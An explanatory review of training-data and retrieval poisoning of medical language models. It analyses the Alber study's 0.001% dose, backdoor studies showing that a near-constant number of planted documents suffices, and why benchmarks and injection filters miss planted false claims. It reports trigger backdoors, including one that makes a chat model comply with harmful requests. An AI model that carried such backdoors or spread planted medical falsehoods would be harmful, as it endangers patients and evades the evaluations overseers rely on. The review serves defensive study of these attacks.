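# Planting medical misinformation in language models through training data or through retrieved documents

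## Where a medical language model's facts come from

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. Clinicians use such models to draft notes and look up guidelines, but Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* that much of the medical use happens outside any clinical system, when patients ask a general-purpose chatbot. An attacker can try to get a false medical claim into the answers by two routes. On the training route, the attacker plants false text in the data a model learns from, so that the claim ends up inside the model. On the retrieval route, the attacker plants false passages in documents that a system searches when it answers, without changing the model.

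Security researchers mostly reserve the word "poisoning" for the training route. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as an attack during the training stage, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) also limits the term to training. Researchers who study retrieval use the word too, as in the title of *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A headline about "poisoned" medical AI can therefore refer to either route, and the two behave quite differently.

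To illustrate the difference, suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen while on warfarin, a blood thinner. The right answer is a warning, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding.

### An answer from the weights

The simpler kind of system has no documents to consult. If it gives a warning about warfarin, that warning comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a vast corpus. The model processes this text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of predicting what follows "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's predictions are largely random. After each attempt, the training process slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines its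 output, and the predictions improve over millions of sentences.

A medical language model has no entry on warfarin that an engineer could open and correct. OpenAI says the model keeps no copies of the sentences it was trained on, which is slightly overstated, since NIST describes a tendency of neural networks to memorise parts of their training data. The knowledge the model can state from its weights is the combined effect of many small adjustments to those numbers during training, and false sentences about warfarin would change the same numbers as true ones.

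Most of the text a language model learns from comes from the open web. OpenAI lists public webpages, forums, blogs and posts among its sources, along with material from partner organisations, users and human trainers. In Dolma 3, an openly published training corpus, the web archive Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents and Wikipedia only 0.067% (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*). Medical text can come from other sources. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, searched The Pile, another open corpus, for medical terms and found most of them in two collections of biomedical literature, PubMed Central and PubMed's abstracts. Terms related to depression, stroke and blood pressure were the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines were among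 the rarest. Training data would presumably contain fewer true sentences to counter a false claim about a rarely mentioned drug, though term counts cannot prove that a model would learn the false claim.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by training it on a smaller set of examples to teach it a task or a manner of answering. The original developer does some of this, and so do hospitals and their suppliers. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that privacy rules often push health systems towards models that run on their own machines, and that building one from scratch costs too much, so many developers adapt a free public model. The adapted model carries over whatever the public model learned from its corpus.

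What the patient reads also depends partly on chance. The model picks among several plausible next words, so the same question can get a warning one time and a vaguer reply the next. Researchers therefore usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of targeted cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted, rather than just saying that an attack worked.

### An answer from retrieved passages

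The other kind of system searches for relevant documents before it answers, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The collection of documents it can search is its retrieval corpus. Software converts each passage in the corpus in advance into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts lie close together. When the patient asks about ibuprofen and warfarin, a component called the retriever converts the question into an embedding too and returns the passages closest to it. The system adds those passages to the model's input along with the question, and the model writes its answer from both.

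*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, a 2024 paper with a long case study on medicine, describes searches of three corpora: a set of textbooks (about 126,000 documents), the clinical reference StatPearls (about 301,000) and a random sample of two million PubMed abstracts out of some 23 million. The three retrievers were Contriever, designed for general text, SPECTER, for scientific papers, and MedCPT, for biomedicine.

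Retrieval does not change a model's weights. A model asked about warfarin still has whatever it learned about the drug in pretraining, and it also receives a few hundred words of retrieved text, which may or may not agree. Hospitals like retrieval because it can tie answers to approved sources. Patil and colleagues accept that it may help, but they want hospitals to check what people tend to assume, which is that the retriever finds the right passages, that the sources are current, and that the answer is faithful to what it cites.

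### Where an outsider's text gets in

An attacker on the training route usually has no access to the developer's computers. False text has to travel the way all web text travels, and other people control every stage. Graf and colleagues wrote the journey down as a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(crawler's text keeps it) × P(filters keep the page)

The site owner decides whether a page allows comments. Whether a comment is kept when the page is collected depends on the crawler, the program that collects pages, and on the software that strips a page down to plain text. Common Crawl or the model developer runs these. The developer alone chooses the filters that the text must then pass. The team scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced comments with planted text in their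 stored copies of such pages, posting nothing on live sites, and ran the copies through the tools that produced the Dolma 3 training dataset. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. Together, these rates mean that planted comments would reach the training data from about 0.13% of pages, or roughly one in 750.

The filters assess whole pages. They discard most pages for being badly formed, not in English or of low quality, so whether a planted comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. The filters kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not far above the 5.5% of pages with altered ones. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that the 3.4% estimate may be too high, because some sites block automated posting in ways that a stored copy does not show, and that a commercial developer's filters may differ from Dolma's.

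The people who control which documents a model can retrieve are different from those who control its training data. If a hospital has assembled its own corpus, an outsider must either gain access to it or get false text into a source the hospital already trusts. If the system searches the open web, the outsider may only need to publish a false page that the search provider indexes. OpenAI's overview of its crawlers describes one for training (GPTBot) and another for search (OAI-SearchBot), and a site owner can block either while allowing the other. If the site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so one false page could enter both the training data and the search results. A third program, ChatGPT-User, may fetch a page when a user asks a question.

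| Entry point | Who controls it | When planted text takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public web page, through to the pretraining corpus | Site owner, then crawler operator, then model developer | When a model trained on that corpus goes into service |
| Fine-tuning examples | Whoever tunes the model: developer, supplier or hospital | When the tuned model goes into service |
| A hospital's own retrieval corpus | Hospital or its supplier | Once the corpus includes the passage and the retriever returns it |
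| Open web search | Site owner and search provider | Once the search index includes the page, or at once if the system fetches the page directly |

The last column matters a good deal to an attacker. Text planted through training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it and releases the model, and the attacker can't speed that up or see whether the text was included. Text planted through retrieved documents can take effect after a short wait.

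A Swedish experiment shows how quickly a false medical claim can reach chatbot answers after it is published online, though not by which route. In March 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, began posting online about "bixonimania", an eye condition she had invented, and over the next two months she uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server. By April, according to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*, answers from Microsoft's Copilot described the condition as intriguing and relatively rare, and answers from Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. A few weeks is very quick for pretraining, and some of these products search the web, so retrieval is the likelier explanation for at least some of the answers. But the newspaper account does not distinguish pretraining from retrieval, so the case should not count as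 evidence for either.

Misinformation can get into trusted sources, including the peer-reviewed papers that a careful hospital would put in its corpus. One peer-reviewed paper cited one of the fake bixonimania studies and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the paper only after *Nature* got in touch.

Planted passages are easy to confuse with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the model follows them. Goh and colleagues warn that imported clinical notes could carry such instructions. A false passage about warfarin only has to look like medical information. It contains no instructions, so a filter that searches for hidden ones has nothing to detect.

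### What the attacker wants

Attackers can have different aims, and results from experiments that test different aims are hard to compare. NIST distinguishes between availability poisoning, which degrades a model's overall performance, targeted poisoning, which changes its output on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning, which changes its output only when a particular trigger is present. Much of the research behind these categories concerns image classifiers and malware detectors, and the categories fit medical text imperfectly.

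The medical attack most similar to availability poisoning aims to increase harmful advice in general, regardless of which patients or drugs it concerns. Alber and colleagues tested this by corrupting 0.001% of the training text. According to NIST, availability attacks are usually noticeable because they lower the model's ordinary performance scores. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, however, summarises the study as finding that harmful completions rose while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, so the tests people normally run can evidently miss a rise in harmful advice across a whole subject.

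An attacker may instead want the model to repeat one false claim, such as that ibuprofen is harmless with warfarin, and stay reliable on everything else. Graf and colleagues tested a mild version of this. They wrote short passages that favoured one of two rival companies, including Pfizer over Moderna as vaccine makers, and mixed them into the pretraining data of small models. They then took new sentences favouring the chosen company, made copies with the two names swapped, and checked which version the model rated as more probable. Without planted text, their largest model preferred the attacker's version 52.5% of the time. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, it did so 71.5% of the time, averaged over three pairs of companies and before any fine-tuning. The planted text did shift the model's preference between brands, but this doesn't show that it could make a model tell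 a patient something false.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, also targeted chosen claims, but they altered a model's weights directly. Fendley and colleagues call this kind of tampering model poisoning, as opposed to data poisoning. The attacker must have the model itself, which someone who can only post text on the web does not, so it belongs to neither the training-data route nor the retrieved-document route.

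The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that a model learns in training but shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study in breast cancer, describes attacks that tie misinformation to trigger words. Testing the model without the trigger doesn't reveal the backdoor. The drawback for the attacker is that somebody has to supply the trigger. Planting a chosen claim about warfarin avoids this problem because patients type the drug's name unprompted.

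Researchers overlook these distinctions when they borrow figures from one another. Graf and colleagues plant preferences, but to estimate how many pages an attacker would need, they take their target number of planted documents from a study of backdoors by Souly and colleagues (2025). That number may also apply to preferences, but it is not safe to assume so, because a well-known drug has much more competition in the training data than a rare trigger, which has almost none.

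An attacker who plants documents for retrieval would naturally aim to spread a specific false claim. The model receives a passage only when it resembles the question, so an attacker who wanted to worsen answers across medicine would have to plant passages on every medical topic.

### Four measures for comparing the routes

Attacker cost is the money, text and access an attacker needs to reach a given attack success rate. Fendley and colleagues define a narrower measure, efficiency, which relates the amount of poisoned data to its effect. Researchers state that amount either as a poison rate, the share of training tokens that is planted, or as a poison count, the number of planted documents. At a fixed rate, a corpus ten times larger requires ten times as much planted text, so the same rate can mean very different counts. Neither figure accounts for planted text that is lost before it reaches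 the corpus. If only a share p of planted texts survives, an attacker who needs n of them in the corpus has to plant n/p.

Fendley and colleagues define persistence as how well an attack continues to affect a model under new conditions, such as further fine-tuning on clean data. Retrieval needs a wider definition because the conditions that change are the contents of the corpus and the competition from other passages. Here, persistence means how long a false claim keeps appearing in answers, and which ordinary system changes it survives, while nobody is trying to remove it.

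Detectability is the chance that a defender notices the poisoning, and it depends on where the defender looks. Fendley and colleagues distinguish the stealthiness of poisoned data from the stealthiness of a poisoned model, and they object that other researchers have used "stealthiness" to mean only that a small share of the data is poisoned. In a retrieval system, the defender can also check the passages behind each answer, if the system records them. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* stresses that diagnoses and recommendations involve degrees of judgement. This makes poisoning harder to detect in medicine, because a passage can mislead by overstating a risk without containing any single sentence that a fact-checker would reject.

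Reversibility is how much work a defender who knows about a false claim must do to restore the earlier answers and be reasonably sure the claim is gone. It is not among the six metrics in Fendley and colleagues' review. It is easily confused with persistence, but a false claim can be both persistent and easy to remove. For example, a false page might sit in a neglected hospital corpus for years and then take a minute to delete.

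## Corrupting 0.001% of the training text

Alber and colleagues at New York University published the best-known experiment on the training route in *Nature Medicine* in early 2025. They trained language models from scratch on text that included false medical articles, and medical experts then read what the models wrote. The study's headline figure, 0.001% of the training tokens, is easy to misread because its meaning depends on which tokens the team counted in the total and what they asked the models to write.

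### What the team poisoned

The Pile is a fixed bundle of 22 text collections. Alber and colleagues classified each collection as "stable" or "vulnerable" by asking whether an outsider could get false text into it if someone assembled it again today. They called a collection vulnerable if nobody checks its contents in a structured way, such as through peer review or government vetting. The seven vulnerable collections were Common Crawl, OpenWebText (a second web crawl), GitHub, Stack Exchange, Hacker News, film subtitles and YouTube subtitles. The other fifteen, including PubMed's abstracts and full papers, counted as stable.

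Some of these classifications are debatable. The team counted Wikipedia as stable because its volunteers police it, but acknowledged that vandalism of less popular articles may go unnoticed and that an edit could be timed to coincide with a data dump. They also counted Books3, which comes from a file-sharing site, as stable because members there voted on uploads. A collection counts as stable if an outsider would struggle to insert text, even if some of its existing text is wrong. TechSpot, a technology news site, pointed out that PubMed still holds treatments that better evidence has since overturned. Most of The Pile's medical text is beyond an ordinary attacker's reach because so much of it comes from PubMed, but the team also described Common Crawl's share as significant.

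The team chose 20 concepts each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that the 60 concepts appeared more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents, or over 230,000 times each on average. The team attacked only some of these concepts and kept the rest as controls, which let them check whether the damage spread beyond the attacked concepts. They produced 5,000 false articles per attacked concept and 50,000 per field, so each field must have had ten targets and ten controls.

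GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model already dated when the study appeared, wrote the articles for less than a fifth of a cent each. They averaged 600 tokens, or about 450 words, and resembled research papers whose conclusions contradicted accepted practice. NYU Langone, the authors' hospital, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the model from writing the articles. The team had all 150,000 within 24 hours, according to Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*.

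### Training at high doses

The main experiment used seven models similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-3, each with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). One was a clean baseline. The other six covered three fields at two poison rates, 0.5% and 1%, with apparently one training run for each combination. Every model was trained on 31.4 billion tokens in 30,000 steps. The team changed the software that feeds text to the six poisoned models so that a random 0.5% or 1% of it came from the false articles. They did not post anything online or edit The Pile's files.

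Several reports got this dose wrong. TechSpot, for example, describes it as 0.5% or 1% of the text about the chosen topics, but the study's supplementary methods define it as a share of all the training text. Only 4.5% of the documents mention any of the 60 concepts, so 0.5% of those documents would be about 0.02% of the corpus, less than a twentieth of the actual dose.

These doses were very high. Half a percent of 31.4 billion tokens is 157 million tokens, and the 50,000 articles for one field total only about 30 million. If each model drew on the articles for a single field, it was trained on every false article about five times at the lower rate and about ten times at the higher one. An attacker who posts on the open web couldn't count on that much repetition. The high doses let the team test whether planted medical text affects a model of this size at all, before looking for the smallest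 dose that does.

That search concentrated on vaccines and included models of 4 billion parameters trained on 104.7 billion tokens over 100,000 steps. Models of both sizes were trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so their training was not cut short by that standard, even though the models were small. Alber and colleagues kept the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text adjusts the weights, flat for nearly all of the smaller models' training. They lowered it gradually for the larger models, so a false article that appeared late in training would have changed the weights less than one that appeared early.

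### How much text is 0.001%?

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the calculation is short:

104.7 billion tokens × 0.00001 = 1.047 million tokens

1.047 million tokens ÷ 600 tokens per article ≈ 1,750 articles

Tangermann quotes the paper's figures of one million tokens out of 100 billion, in 2,000 articles that would fill about 1,500 pages. That averages 500 tokens per article, so either the vaccine articles were a little shorter than the others or the team rounded, though it makes no practical difference. The model trained for 100,000 steps, and the million tokens equal the amount of text in one step.

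Most of the other 99.999% of the training text has nothing to do with vaccines, so it does not contradict the false articles. If 0.1% of the corpus concerned vaccines, that would be about 105 million tokens, and the planted million would make up roughly 1% of the vaccine text. The real share of vaccine text may be higher or lower, but the poison rate will always be lower across the whole corpus than within the topic.

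Alber and colleagues put the 2,000 articles directly into the training data, so all of them reached the model. An attacker on the open web would have to publish more than 2,000 for that many to reach a model.

### What the experts found

These were base models, which had only been pretrained and could continue text but had not learned to answer questions. The team therefore gave them the opening words of a sentence about some aspect of a concept, such as its symptoms, risks or treatment, and had them write at least 30 more tokens. The team varied the concept's name with synonyms from a medical thesaurus and used a setting that lets the model vary its wording. Medical experts then judged whether each passage was harmful. Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a repost of a *New Scientist* article, reports 5,400 passages for the high-dose experiments. Tian and Rizoiu's *Misinformation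 Without Triggers* (2026) describes the review as blinded, which means the experts did not know which model had written a passage. Blinding matters a good deal because whether a vague sentence about a drug is harmful is partly a matter of opinion.

At 0.5% and 1% corruption, the poisoned models produced more harmful text than the baseline. Kowatek lists flat denials that covid-19 vaccines or antidepressants work, and a claim that metoprolol can treat asthma. Metoprolol is a blood-pressure drug of a type that can narrow the airways, so taking it for asthma could cause serious harm.

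More surprisingly, the poisoned models also wrote more harmful text about the control concepts, which none of the false articles targeted, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report. The experiment doesn't show why. An article about one drug will mention other drugs and diseases in passing, so some of the false claims may have been about the control concepts. The articles also all read like confident research papers with wrong conclusions, and a small model could learn that style along with the claims. Either way, these amounts of false text would not have given an attacker a model that was wrong about one drug and reliable on the rest.

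The results at each rate are as follows. The token and article counts are calculations from the lengths of the training runs.

| Poison rate | Planted text | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of 31.4 billion tokens | 314 million tokens, or about 520,000 article readings | More harmful text than the clean baseline |
| 0.5% of 31.4 billion tokens | 157 million tokens, or about 260,000 article readings | More harmful text than the baseline, on control concepts as well |
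| 0.01%, vaccines | About 10.5 million tokens if the model read 104.7 billion | Over 10% of answers contained wrong information |
| 0.001%, vaccines | About 1.05 million tokens if the model read 104.7 billion | Over 7% of answers harmful; a "4.8 percent increase" in the 4-billion-parameter model |

The figures of 10% and 7% come from Kowatek, which gives neither the size of the model nor the rate for a clean one. They don't measure the harm caused by the poison alone, since a small clean model will also write some dangerous falsehoods about vaccines. They do suggest that harm falls much more slowly than the amount of planted text, since a tenfold cut in that text lowered the rate from somewhat over 10% to somewhat over 7%.

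The reported increase is the better measure because it is a comparison with clean training, but it could mean either 4.8 percentage points or 4.8% more than before. Percentage points are much more likely, given how many passages were reviewed. At a harm rate of about 7%, a relative rise of 4.8% would be a change from 6.9% to 7.2%, and the experts would have had to read tens of thousands of passages from each model to distinguish that from chance. Alber and colleagues describe reviewing hundreds. One or two hundred passages from each model would be enough to detect a rise of 4.8 points, say from 2.4% to 7.2%.

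On that reading, about one extra passage in twenty was harmful. This is a serious defect in something patients might consult, but more than nine passages in ten were still not harmful, so Tangermann's summary that the entire model falls apart greatly overstates the damage.

Alber and colleagues describe 0.001% as the smallest dose at which they found a statistically significant rise in harm. Statistical significance depends partly on how many passages the experts read. A larger review might have detected an effect at a lower dose, so rates below 0.001% may not be safe.

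### Why the benchmarks missed it

Alber and colleagues also gave their models seven standard tests. Two measure general language ability. In LAMBADA the model supplies the last word of a story passage, and in HellaSwag it picks the most likely continuation of a scene. The other five are medical. MedQA uses questions from medical licensing exams, MedMCQA uses questions from medical entrance exams, and PubMedQA has yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. The last two are the clinical knowledge and professional medicine sections of MMLU, a large general exam for language models. The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on all five medical tests.

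NYU Langone calls this unexpected. It is less so once one works out what these tests are able to detect. A test score is an estimate from a limited number of questions, and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. MedQA has 1,273 questions. For a model that gets 30% of them right, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, or about 16 answers. If poisoning spoiled ten answers, the score would fall by 0.8 points, and nobody would think anything of it.

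| Test | Questions | Standard error at 30% correct | The same in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 0.7 points | 30 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 1.3 points | 16 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 2.0 points | 10 |
| MMLU medical sections | 272 and 265 | 2.8 points each | 7 or 8 each |

The formula slightly understates how sensitive the tests can be. Both models answer the same questions, so a tester can make a more sensitive comparison by looking only at those on which they differ. But weak models differ on many questions for no particular reason. If two of them disagreed on 200 MedQA questions, chance alone would produce a gap of about 14 answers, so a gap of ten would still be unremarkable.

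Poisoning would also be unlikely to spoil even ten answers, because so few questions concern the poisoned concepts. MedMCQA has 4,183 questions on more than 2,000 healthcare topics, or roughly two per topic. If the questions were evenly spread, about 20 would involve a model's ten poisoned concepts. At 30% accuracy, the model would have got about six of those right without the poison. Losing all six would lower its score by 0.15 points, about a fifth of the standard error. PubMedQA is even less suited to detecting poisoning. It supplies the abstract along with the question, so a model can often find the answer there and relies less on what it learned in training.

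The small models may also have had too little medical knowledge for false articles to lower their scores. Most of these tests are multiple choice, usually with four options, so guessing earns about 25%. A model with 1.3 billion parameters and no training in answering questions probably scores not far above that on a doctors' exam. This is an inference from the models' size, since the reports of the study say only that scores were comparable. If it is right, equal scores prove very little. Language models tend to favour an option because of its position in the list, so Alber and colleagues also presented the options in every possible order and averaged the results. This makes the scores fairer, but the models may still have been guessing.

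Low scores can't be the whole explanation, though, because much stronger models have shown a similar pattern. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers that discouraged vaccination and another on sound answers. The poisoned copy recommended a vaccine for 20.4% of patient notes, compared with 99.5% for the soundly tuned copy. Yet it scored 78.9% on MedQA, compared with 81.9% for the other copy.

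Yang and colleagues conclude that the poisoned models performed at the same level as the clean ones, which is a little generous. On MedMCQA, the vaccine-poisoned model scored 69.9% and its clean counterpart 73.6%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gap is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions. But a model they had poisoned to order unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three tests. A hospital would have no clean counterpart for comparison, and a score of nearly 70% on MedMCQA would give it no reason for suspicion.

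More questions do not help much if the tester looks only at the average score. Tian and Rizoiu continued the training of a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about the spleen, trained a matching copy on true statements, and gave both the full MMLU exam of 14,042 questions. The model trained on false statements scored only 0.2 points lower than the copy. Both had dropped about 8 points from their starting scores, because further training on narrow material makes a model forget other things. In anatomy, however, the model trained on false statements dropped 15.6 points, nearly twice its average loss. Some of that drop would also be ordinary forgetting, but it shows that a large loss in one subject can be hard to notice in the overall score.

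Another limitation of multiple-choice tests is that they never require the model to write anything. Tian and Rizoiu compared which of two answers a model assigned a higher probability with what it wrote in open-ended responses. In three families of models, some responses stated the planted falsehood even though the model had assigned the true answer a higher probability. They found no cases of the reverse. A model can therefore pick the right option in an exam and still tell a patient the wrong thing. The experts in the Alber study read free text, which is probably a large part of why they found harm that the exams had missed.

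### How far the result carries

Kowatek mentions only one clean baseline for the six poisoned models. Training involves chance, so even two models trained on the same clean text will differ somewhat, and a statistical test that only counts harmful passages can't separate that difference from the effect of the poison. Tian and Rizoiu measured such differences by training each of their models five times and scoring how often the clean models picked a particular false answer in a geography game. In their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, that rate had a standard deviation of 4.9 points between runs, as large as the whole rise that Alber and colleagues found at 0.001%. In models with 1.5 billion parameters or more, the standard deviation was between 0.2 and 1.4 points, too little to explain most of the rise. A geography game is only a rough guide to medical harm, but these results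 suggest that the effect at the lowest dose is probably real and that its exact size is uncertain. The high-dose results are more certain, since the effect appeared at both rates.

The models also differ from the ones people use. After pretraining, developers fine-tune a chatbot to follow requests, which is called instruction tuning, and usually train it to avoid dangerous advice. The models in this study had neither kind of training. Alber and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for tuned models, but they do so when discussing their repair trials, none of which significantly reduced the harm. There is some reason to expect a difference, because when Graf and colleagues instruction-tuned models with planted brand preferences, most of the preference disappeared in the larger ones. That finding weakens the case for applying the Alber figures to chatbots but doesn't refute it, since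 a brand preference may be easier to remove than a false claim about a vaccine.

The choice of openings also affects the figures. Of the ten that the team used for vaccines, half mention risks, dangers, side effects or what a vaccine may cause. A base model continues the text it is given, so an opening about a vaccine's dangers is likely to produce a list of dangers. The clean model was given the same openings, so the comparison is fair, but the 7% rate applies to openings like these. The rate might be much lower for a parent who asks a chatbot when a child's next vaccination is due, and closer to 7% for one who is worried about side effects.

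All the models learned from one corpus, The Pile, which is unusually rich in medical research because of its PubMed collections. A corpus made up almost entirely of web pages would contain fewer scientific papers that contradict a false claim, so the same dose might do more damage. It would also contain more of the vaccine misinformation already on the web, so the clean model would start out worse and the planted text might add less. The study can't show which effect would be larger. Its false articles were also rather uniform, since one model wrote them all in one style. Misinformation from many human authors might be harder for a model to absorb, or easier if the variety leads it to learn the claim rather than the wording.

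### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the pretraining experiment on a larger or newer model. The researchers calculated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, Meta's open model of 2023, would take 40,000 articles, but they did not carry it out. That figure applies the same 0.001% to LLaMA 2's 2 trillion training tokens, a corpus about 19 times larger than the one they used. Some coverage gives the impression that the study tested large models, and NYU Langone incorrectly writes that the researchers injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

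Later studies each share some features of the Alber experiment. The closest is by Graf and colleagues, who also pretrained models from scratch and corrupted as little as 0.001% of the training text. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, the same as the smaller size in the Alber study, and their only medical example was a preference between two vaccine makers.

Researchers have also poisoned the pretraining of larger models for other purposes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the backdoor study by Souly and colleagues, tested models with up to 13 billion parameters and up to 260 billion training tokens. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) includes a denial-of-service attack that worked at 0.001%, but this attack makes a model useless when a trigger appears and does not teach it anything false. These experiments show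 that very small doses can affect larger models. They provide little evidence about false medical facts, which face far more competing text than a rare trigger does.

Other teams have planted false facts in larger and newer models, but only after pretraining and at far higher concentrations. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training models with up to 7 billion parameters only on statements about 52 facts, few of them medical. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. When at least 90% were false, they preferred it in more than 55%, and the largest model was the most affected. Tian and Rizoiu used 1,000 false statements per country to plant false capitals in eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time.

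So size alone does not seem to protect a model from learning something false. None of these studies tests whether the effect of a trace of false medical text among trillions of tokens would last through the rest of a modern model's training, which is the situation the 0.001% figure is usually taken to describe. Testing this would mean pretraining a large model once for each dose and at least twice on clean text, which few organisations could afford. The estimate of 40,000 articles for LLaMA 2 also assumes that an attacker has to maintain the same share of the text as the corpus grows, an assumption the Alber study did not test.

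## How much planted text training needs

An attacker would need 40,000 articles for LLaMA 2 only if success depends on the share of training text that is poisoned. If it depends on the number of poisoned articles, the roughly 2,000 that affected the smaller model would also be enough for LLaMA 2. The gap between the two estimates widens as the training corpus grows. The table applies both assumptions to the lowest dose in the Alber study, counting 500 tokens per article.

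| Training corpus | Articles needed if the rate decides | Articles needed if the count decides |
|---|---|---|
| 104.7 billion tokens (Alber study) | About 2,000 | About 2,000 |
| 2 trillion tokens (LLaMA 2) | 40,000 | About 2,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 200,000 | About 2,000 |

Models trained on more text are harder to poison if an attack's success depends on the share of training text that is planted. If it depends on the number of planted documents instead, these models are no harder to poison and may be easier, because a larger crawl takes in more pages where outsiders can add text.

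### A near-constant number of documents

The main evidence on how many planted documents are needed comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions. They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and corpus size, with corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each corpus and trained each configuration three times, producing 72 models in all.

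The planted documents created a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish when its input contains a trigger. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger means the text has noticeably broken down. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

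The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the dose for the largest model was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the training text

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard 12 billion training tokens. The rates differed by a factor of more than 20, but the attack worked about equally well. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of every size, after they had processed a similar number of planted documents.

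Souly and colleagues then varied the poison rate more directly, from 0.1% to 5%. They resumed training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again followed the number of planted examples the model had processed. The examples were less effective when many fell in the same batch, the group of texts a model processes in one training step. They suspect the model needs a certain number of separate steps on planted text, but did not test this.

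Another experiment poisoned Pythia at three points, after about a quarter, half and nearly all of its normal training. Four batches made up entirely of planted text were enough regardless of how much clean text the model had already processed. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so four held about 4,100, far more than 250. The required count may therefore stay constant as the corpus grows but still vary a good deal with the behaviour and with how the planted text is distributed, so it would be a mistake to treat 250 as a general threshold.

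The number of planted examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many planted ones the attack needed. A later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found that a different backdoor grew stronger with model size on a fixed corpus of 100 billion tokens. That backdoor still had some effect when planted text made up 0.0005% of the corpus, or about 500,000 tokens.

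All of these attacks rely on a trigger, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

### True text competes with a drug claim

More clean text adds no counterexamples to a nonsense trigger, but it would normally add counterexamples to a false claim about warfarin. These appear in guidelines, drug leaflets, research papers and forum posts by patients repeating what their doctor told them.

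A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose n planted documents say that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and c documents say that it isn't. The false share s of the text on this point is

s = n ÷ (n + c), so n = c × s ÷ (1 − s)

If the corpus contains 400 documents with the warning (c = 400), an attacker needs about 44 planted documents for a 10% share of the combined total, 400 for half and 3,600 for 90%. If the corpus and the number of warnings both grow tenfold, so do all three numbers, which means the attacker has to plant a fixed fraction of the corpus rather than a fixed number of documents. With a nonsense trigger, c is zero because no other documents contain it. The planted text then has a 100% share from the first document, and the attacker only needs enough of it for the model to learn the behaviour.

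Most medical claims would fall somewhere between these cases. Only true documents about the same point compete directly with the planted ones, and there may be few of them even for a famous drug. The 44 documents in the example might also be too few for a model to learn anything from, whatever their share. An attacker would have to plant enough documents to reach both the necessary share and the necessary number.

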